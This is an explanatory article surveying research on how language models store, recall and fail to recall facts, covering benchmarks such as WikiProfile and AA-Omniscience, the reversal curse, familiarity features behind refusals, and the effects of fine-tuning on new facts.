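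This does not fully reconcile the two overshadowing studies. Zhang and colleagues write that they trained their models until they converged, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest there should be little overshadowing by then. The models may have stopped training at different stages. Zhang and colleagues' models above 2.8 billion parameters also came from several families, so they differed in more than size.

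Among models trained on ordinary text, there is little sign that the wrong answers of larger models are more likely to be popular ones. Ni and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. When the models named the wrong director, that person was more popular than the right one in 56%, 48% and 55% of cases, respectively. For songs, the figures were 60%, 44% and 52%. These percentages do not measure overshadowing directly, because a popular answer need not come from a fact with a similar context. The evidence that overshadowing grows with size therefore comes mainly from artificial facts and models of up to 13 billion parameters, while the evidence that recall improves with size comes from real facts and much larger models.

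## Wikipedia facts that are stored but not recalled

An overshadowed fact can remain in a model's weights even though the model gives the wrong answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to recall facts from Wikipedia that they have stored. Suppose a model can't name Oasis as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. An ordinary accuracy test counts this as the same error whether the fact is missing from the weights or stored but not recalled. Making the model larger or training it on more text could add a missing fact, but might not help the model recall one it already has.

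### Ten questions about each fact

WikiProfile, a benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts. One fact comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the questions test whether a model has encoded the fact, meaning stored it in its weights. Both give the model the article's text up to just before Paterson's name. The model continues the text in one and answers a question about the bassist in the other. This is close to what the model had to do in pre-training if its corpus included the article.

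Four more questions leave out the article. Two are direct questions that ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in a more conversational style. The other two are reverse questions that name the bassist and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

A model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the article's text. They count it as known if the model passes all four closed-book questions without that text. They test knowledge with and without thinking, which is text that a model generates before its final answer, but they test encoding only without it. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

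| Profile | With the article's text | Without the article's text |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails to name Paterson | Fails at least one of the four questions, even with thinking |
| Recall failure | Names Paterson | Fails at least one of the four questions, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Names Paterson | Passes all four without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Names Paterson | Passes all four, but only with thinking |
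| Inference without encoding | Fails to name Paterson | Passes all four, but only with thinking |

In the last case, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts or guessed it, or the encoding test may have missed a stored fact.

### What 13 models encode and recall

The table shows the share of facts with each profile, in per cent, for five of the 13 models:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
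|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, both models recalled more than half of these. Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know, compared with 5–20% of those they had not encoded.

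In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models had stored many more facts, so there were more facts they could fail to recall.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking narrowed this gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5. The researchers conclude that the strongest models have stored most rare facts and that the difficulty is now in recalling them.

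Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose the article's text made no difference, and a model passed each question independently with a probability of 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones. It would encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, but know only 81% of the popular facts and 52% of the rare ones. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Even so, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 directly recalled fell from 83% on the two direct questions alone to about 65% when it had to pass all four.

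Even the rare facts in WikiProfile appear in Wikipedia articles, which leave out many rarer ones. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence about birthdays that appear in a single obituary.

### Facts learned in one direction

The reverse questions test a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in only one order, with either the name or the description first. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description 50% of the time and never gave the right name, which it rated no more probable than a random one.

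GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Models can easily reverse such a statement when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they store or recall it. A key–value memory would behave this way, because storing a value under "Tom Cruise" creates no entry under "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL also worked in only one direction.

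The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) argue that even training on trillions of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may not appear in both orders. They also trained models on reversed text, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

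The asymmetry is smaller in WikiProfile. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models store the link in both directions but recall it less reliably in reverse.

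Multiple-choice questions are weak evidence for that, though. If the options are the band Love and Money and three other bands, the model can start from each band and check whether Paterson was its bassist. This is the same as answering the direct question, so a model that has stored the fact in only one direction could still answer correctly.

### Other names and other wordings

A model's answer can also depend on which name the question uses. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same facts under different names. Its question set, RedirectQA, is built from Wikipedia's redirects, such as the one from "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered that Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, is an actor. It got the sport of the footballer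 José García Castro wrong, but got it right when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II.

In a preliminary test, Pythia-12B answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. In most of these pairs, it was right only when the question used the name in the article's title, but in 608 it was right only with the alternative name. In the main experiment, differences in spelling or accents had much less effect than aliases and abbreviations.

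A model seems to share at least some facts between names, rather than storing a separate copy under each one. Nishida and colleagues counted how often names appeared in the training corpora of ten models. When a question used the title name, accuracy depended on how often the person or thing appeared under any name. Once they accounted for this, the frequency of the title name itself made little difference, although the correlations were weak. A model may also answer a question about Jack Back wrongly only because it has not linked the pseudonym to Guetta.

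In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used rewording to sort errors into types. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from SimpleQA and a similar set, TriviaQA, and varied the wording, the instructions and the method of picking tokens. If any variation produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation. With ten rewordings of each question, 62% of errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never got the answer right but expressed uncertainty at least once.

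Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between the article's wording and the conversational one. Both results can be true because overall accuracy stays the same if about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Another reason is that Kim and colleagues needed only one success among many attempts.

Lucky guesses could therefore distort the results. If a model guesses right one time in ten and its guesses are independent, ten wordings will produce at least one right answer 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not, on average, make the right answer more probable. This makes it less likely that the rewordings contained hints, but it doesn't rule out lucky guesses. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of 30 rewordings produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. The researchers call the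 share of confabulations an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, since further rewordings can only reduce it. But if some of the successes were lucky guesses, more of the knowledge may be missing than that share suggests.

The two types of error do respond differently to correction. Kim and colleagues tested several methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and correct errors. Given only the original wording, the methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations.

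When one of the instructions told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Semantic illusions stayed almost the same, at 64%. One expression of uncertainty under any variation was enough to reclassify a confabulation, so these figures do not measure how often the models would decline to answer in normal use.

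### How thinking helps recall

Surprisingly, thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations: thinking could make a model's answers more varied, so that at least one is right, let the model work out the answer from other facts, or help it recall the fact itself. Greater variety can't be the main reason in models trained to think, because thinking made them give the right answer more consistently, although Gemma 3 models became less consistent when told to reason step by step. The researchers favour recall over working out the answer, because the questions need only one fact and thinking helped mostly with facts the model had encoded.

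Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why thinking helps. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions that follow fixed templates. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original.

| | SimpleQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
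| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless text therefore produced most of the gain in accuracy. Some of that gain may come from switching the model into thinking mode, but repeating "Let me think." helped more than including it once, so length matters too. Each extra token lets the network do more computation before it answers, which the researchers call a computational buffer. But results on SimpleQA got worse with more than about 2,000 tokens of filler. When the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per question, filler never did as well as real thinking.

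The content of the thinking also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered Jitari Malla without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model again answered Birendra, but when given filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, recalled facts helped more than filler. The researchers call this factual priming, since related facts make the right one easier to recall. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's model trained on one biography per person could name a person's employer only after being given the rest of the biography.

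However, the facts a model recalls while thinking may be false. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Reasoning models do not by default think in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that they recall facts better when told to think step by step, though they don't need this prompt for mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved their recall.

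### Stored or guessed?

WikiProfile's conclusions depend on whether the article's text helps the model recall a stored fact or guess one it hasn't stored. The text about Love and Money gives the city, the year and the other members' names. A model that knows a lot about Glasgow's music scene might guess Paterson from these details without having stored the fact.

Calderon and colleagues had a language model choose answers that the preceding text did not make obvious. They told it to reject, for instance, "South Africa" as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. They also did not allow thinking in the encoding test, so that models could not reason their way to an answer. The strongest models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts when more than 99% of the gradable answers had to be right. This result makes random guessing an unlikely explanation, although a model can make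 the same good guess every time.

The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts from the same texts, so the texts alone are not enough to produce the answers. But a larger model stores more knowledge about the world and is also better at guessing. A stricter control would use facts from after the models' training ended, which the models could only get right by guessing.

Thinking helped mainly with encoded facts, but this also doesn't settle whether it retrieves those facts or helps the model guess, because an answer that is easy to guess from the article may also be easy to guess after some thought. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) leaves the same ambiguity. When Llama 3.1 8B failed a question, the researchers gave it the first token of the right answer. This fixed 60% of the failures that thinking could also fix, but only 27% of the others. Thinking and the first-token hint may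 retrieve the same stored facts, or both may work best on questions with few plausible answers.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts without giving the model hints. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it was missing. They scored the answers once using the models' output probabilities and once using a linear classifier, trained on other questions, that read the models' internal vectors. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scored higher. The classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average than the output probabilities, from 14% more in Llama 3 8B to 57% more in Gemma 2 9B.

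For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it. This is good evidence that the weights hold some information about those facts. But the classifier only had to recognise an answer that the researchers supplied, which takes less information than producing it.

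A fact can also be partly stored, as in the calculations about limited memory. An easier prompt may then both reveal the stored part and help the model guess the rest. Suppose an answer could be any of 1,024 musicians, so naming the right one takes 10 bits. If the article's text narrows the choice to eight, the weights need to supply only 3 bits. A model that had stored only those 3 bits would pass the encoding test, but it would fail a question that didn't narrow the choice, because the other 7 bits were never in its weights.

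## How a model judges whether it knows a name

A model that has stored only part of a fact, or none of it, can avoid a false statement by saying it doesn't know. To do this at the right times, it needs some internal sign of whether it has facts about the person or thing in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such signs in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Some directions in the models' vectors are active almost only for names the model has facts about, and others almost only for names it doesn't.

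### Features for known and unknown names

The researchers found these directions with sparse autoencoders. Such a network rewrites each vector $x$ as a constant $b$ plus a sum of fixed directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

It can use thousands of directions $d_j$, but training keeps nearly all the strengths $a_j$ at zero for any one vector. Each direction therefore tends to be active for only one kind of input, and researchers call it a feature.

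Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested whether the base models could give attributes of each, such as a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they checked which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature that was active for 90% of the known names and 5% of the unknown ones, for example, would get a separation score of 85 points. To find features that work for any kind of name, they looked for those with the highest minimum score across the four groups.

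In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. This fits the earlier evidence that a model looks up a name in its early layers. The best "known" feature was active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the best "unknown" feature for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

As a further test, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

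| Share of songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the "known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| the "unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The signal is useful but far from perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, neither feature was active for at least 41% of the new songs. In Gemma 2 9B, more than a fifth of the new songs counted as known, perhaps because some titles repeat older ones. A recogniser with limited memory should also mistake some new names for known ones, just as a model with limited memory gives some false claims the same confidence as true ones.

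Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation, at most 0.07, between each feature's activity and the probability of the token in ordinary web text. They checked this because famous names are easier to predict token by token, so the features might have reflected only how predictable the text is.

### Raising the signals

The researchers tested whether the features affect what a model says, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names. When they added a multiple of the "unknown" feature's direction to the model's vectors, a technique known as steering, it declined almost every question. When they removed that direction from the weights, it declined far fewer than before.

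Raising the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model hallucinate. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the signal was raised. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising the signal did not reduce refusals at all, so the evidence that these features control behaviour is stronger for the "unknown" feature.

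The steering was also very strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the model's own at those layers. The experiment therefore shows what the features can do, but not how much they contribute in normal use.

The features affect recall as well as refusal. Some attention heads in later layers extract attributes from the last token of a name, and they attend to that token more when the name is known. Raising the "known" signal increased this attention, and raising the "unknown" signal reduced it, even for known names. The reduction was not consistent, though. In Gemma 2 9B, the best "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature did in only one of ten comparisons.

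A model can have such a signal without reporting it accurately. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how a similar signal leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to answer or refuse. The researchers approximated the model's MLP layers with a network of 30 million features, worked out which features influenced one another, and tested the result by changing features in Haiku itself.

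Given the beginning of a sentence about the sport Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, Haiku continued it with "pickleball". Such a sentence normally goes on to name a sport, and the model had no information about Batkin. When asked the same thing in a user's question, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure by that name.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of features they labelled "can't answer". The chat format activates these features whatever the question is, so the assistant declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect, and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. A familiar name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features.

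The researchers compared four names:

| Name in the question | "Known" features | "Can't answer" features | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Inactive | Active | Declines to name a sport |
| Michael Jordan | Active | Inactive or weaker | Basketball |
| Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines to name a paper |
| Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | Names a paper by other people |

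When asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model did not produce one of his papers. Its stored knowledge did include the fact that Karpathy works on deep learning, which was enough for a plausible guess.

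Interventions support this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough in the Karpathy question, Haiku declined to answer. When they activated those features in the Batkin question, it named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of basketball.

A familiar name can switch off a model's refusal to answer even when the model can't recall the particular fact. A model that recognises a person's name can usually recall facts about them too, because a corpus that often mentions a person also tends to state many facts about that person. The exception is when the person is well known but the fact is rare. This may be why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew, although Kalai and colleagues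 did not look inside the model. A model might also make the opposite mistake and decline a question about a pseudonym it doesn't recognise, even if it has stored the answer under the person's usual name.

The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and interventions worked only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. It is also unclear whether a real Karpathy paper was missing from Haiku's weights or was stored but not recalled.

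### A model that answers by default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Kazei uses "confabulation" to mean a confident wrong answer. Kazei tested the model on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, 488 of which concerned events after its training data ended. Qwen answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong.

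Qwen declined 147 questions, all about later events, and nearly all of these questions named a year. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got 156 wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars. It seems to decline because of a date in the question rather than because it lacks the fact.

Kazei searched 32,768 features for any that marked refusals or wrong answers. Several marked the wording of refusals, including apologies and official-sounding phrases. One of these was active in every refusal and made the word "As" more likely, which begins Qwen's usual "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The features most typical of wrong answers reflected only the topic, phrasing or format, and none marked confabulation in general.

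Strengthening the feature for "As" changed the most likely first word to a refusal opening in all 30 wrong answers that Kazei tested. But only about a third of the full responses became refusals. After "As of 2024", the model could still state something false. Forcing the model to begin with the same words worked equally well. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, but at least 93% of the correct answers stayed correct. The feature therefore seems to control how a response begins, while the facts come from elsewhere.

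This result conflicts with the Claude study about the default, but the two studies examined different models. Their accounts of hallucination are closer than they first seem. Haiku can make something up without a dedicated hallucination feature being active, because a familiar name is enough to suppress the refusal. Qwen guesses unless something triggers a refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues examined the last token of the name in the middle layers, whereas Kazei searched for features at the end of the prompt, after the last layer. Qwen could have a familiarity signal at the name that no longer shows up where Kazei looked. Kazei may also have missed a marker of confabulation by using a single autoencoder, which captured only about half of the variation in the vectors.

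Other models do show signs of an upcoming error. In an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the feature ranks them correctly about 73% of the time. It is also active on news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

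Some of that accuracy could come from the question itself, because some kinds of question are harder than others. Kazei controlled for this by comparing classifiers given a model's vectors with classifiers given only features of the question. On PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, the classifiers given Llama 3.2 3B's vectors were about 25 percentage points better at predicting whether its answer would be right. The improvement was about 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and about 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. How well a model's vectors predict its errors thus varies a lot between model families, and in this comparison size made little difference.

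### What pre-training and post-training contribute

The familiarity signal comes from pre-training. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in Gemma's base model, using autoencoders trained on that model's vectors for pre-training text. The same features also changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Post-training apparently connected refusals to this existing signal.

Training on next-token prediction favors a signal for how familiar a name is. Suppose a model is predicting which sport a person plays. If the name is familiar, the model can lower its loss by using what it has stored about that person. If the name is unfamiliar, it does better by giving each sport a probability that matches how common it is. A signal that adjusts attention to the name could help in both cases. But pre-training does little to teach a base model to turn low familiarity into "I don't know", because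 text in the corpus usually continues with an answer.

Haiku's behaviour fits this division, since the chat format that activates its "can't answer" features is introduced in post-training. The pickleball answer is weaker evidence, because it came from the finished model run without the chat format, not from a base model.

Kazei suggests that post-training also determines the default. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, compared with about 37% for Qwen, with Gemma 2 2B in between. Llama's developers had looked for questions that their models answered confidently but wrongly, and trained them to decline such questions. Kazei found no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. But Ferrando and colleagues cite a passage in the Gemma 2 report about training examples that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations, so the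 difference may be only of degree. The families also differ in their pre-training, and Kazei acknowledges that the experiments can't separate the two influences. Giving the same base model two kinds of post-training would isolate the effect of post-training.

### Knowing more and abstaining well

A current commercial model can know more than its rivals without being better at abstaining when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports knowledge and abstention separately in its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Models answer the benchmark's 3,000 questions, on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, argues that tests based on accuracy are probably a major reason why models still struggle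 with facts, because they reward guessing.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. People often misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%, it answers 10 of the other 20 wrongly. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

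Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads on both accuracy, with 79%, and net score, with 67. The difference between the two means that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. No model except Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, so with a 4% hallucination rate, neither Gemini model can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 therefore beats both by at least 13 percentage points on correct answers, but it also gives at least about three times as many wrong answers.

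LFM3-1.7B has the next-lowest rate, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters. A model can score well on this measure without knowing much, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Two successive versions of one model illustrate the same point. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the previous version of the benchmark. The last two rows follow from the published figures:

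| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but the extra wrong answers cancelled out the gain. Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

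Increasing a model's size consistently improves its recall of facts, but not its judgment of whether it knows them. Among open models, Artificial Analysis (2026) generally finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy, in line with the results for references and obscure facts. But in the first round of results, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger Chinese open model, because Llama's hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest at the time.

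A model with a low error rate may still decline questions it could have answered. One way to check is to make a cautious model answer the questions it declined. Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini by telling it that errors carried no penalty. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so most of its abstentions had been justified.

Each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rates also reflect different questions for different models. Fable 5.2's rate covers the hardest fifth of the benchmark. Many of those questions may concern subjects it otherwise knows well, and if Fable works like Haiku, familiarity with a subject makes it likely to guess.

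## What happens when new facts are taught after pre-training

Post-training affects when a model answers, but its examples also contain facts, some of which will be new to the model. Researchers had often suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment that later studies have built on.

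### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

The researchers first had to find out which facts the model already knew. They put each question to a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in ten different prompts, each with four example questions and answers. For every prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token, and 16 more answers drawn at random according to its probabilities. That made ten top answers and 160 sampled ones per question, which they used to sort the facts:

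| Category | Top answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, going through the set 50 times, and varied the share of facts the model didn't already know. The test used other questions about the same kinds of fact, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training.

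The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. When half of the training questions were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, then fell to 38.8% as the model learned the unknown facts. When all of them were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the whole test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on the highly known questions, which should have been easy for the model.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear model that explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy. In this model, learning a training set of only known facts would raise accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and learning one of only unknown facts would lower it by 8.3. If half of the set is unknown, those facts would lower accuracy by about 4 points, roughly the drop just described.

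Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on kinds of facts that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers took this to mean that the model had learned a general habit of answering without relying on its knowledge from pre-training. Stopping the fine-tuning early, removing the unknown facts, and changing their answers to "I don't know" each reduced the harm.

The experiment used only one model, and it did not distinguish facts the model had lost from facts it still stored but could no longer recall. Some of the "unknown" facts may have been partly stored, since a model can hold information about an answer even if it never gives that answer in 1,000 attempts.

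### Places called Bergadena

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the habit explanation with two others. New facts might push out old ones because the model is running out of room, or they might interfere with old facts about similar names.

They first repeated the original experiment with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, training it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop, and fine-tuning itself did little harm.

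To tell the three explanations apart, the researchers invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm comes from a general habit of guessing, it should be equal for both kinds of name. If it comes from a lack of room, it should grow with the number of facts, whatever the places are called.

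The model learned every new fact in both cases. After a million facts about name-like places, it had lost 39 points on real places it used to know. After a million facts about identifiers, it had lost at most 4. In a further test with 10,000 facts, the researchers replaced one or two parts of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar the base model's vectors for these names were to its vectors for real cities, where 1 means that they point in the same direction:

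| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence for interference, because the similarities existed before the fine-tuning. It also rules out a lack of room as the cause of this loss, which was already unlikely. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts contain about 8 million bits, and the model could hold about 3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. A full model might behave differently.

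The evidence against a habit of guessing is weaker. A model might learn to guess only when a question resembles the ones it was trained on, and the name "Loc_fcfb46ee" does not resemble "Milan". The test also covered only facts that the model had learned well, but a habit of guessing should mainly affect its answers about facts it hasn't learned.

### A law of forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with the same kind of linear memory that confused the Space Needle with the Colosseum. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Milan's score for Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The model forgets where Milan is once some other country's score overtakes Italy's. The researchers estimate the probability of this as

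$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j^2$$

Here $m$ is the lead that the right answer had before fine-tuning, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\rho_j$ is the overlap between the old key and the $j$-th of $M$ new ones. Because $g$ is a decreasing function, a fact with a larger lead is safer. The total $S$ grows with both the number of new facts and their overlap. For instance, 10,000 new facts with an overlap of 0.1 each do as much harm as a million with an overlap of 0.01 each, because $S$ is 100 in both cases.

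The law correctly predicts that accuracy falls more on less secure facts. After fine-tuning, accuracy was about 21 points lower on "maybe known" facts and 13 points lower on highly known ones.

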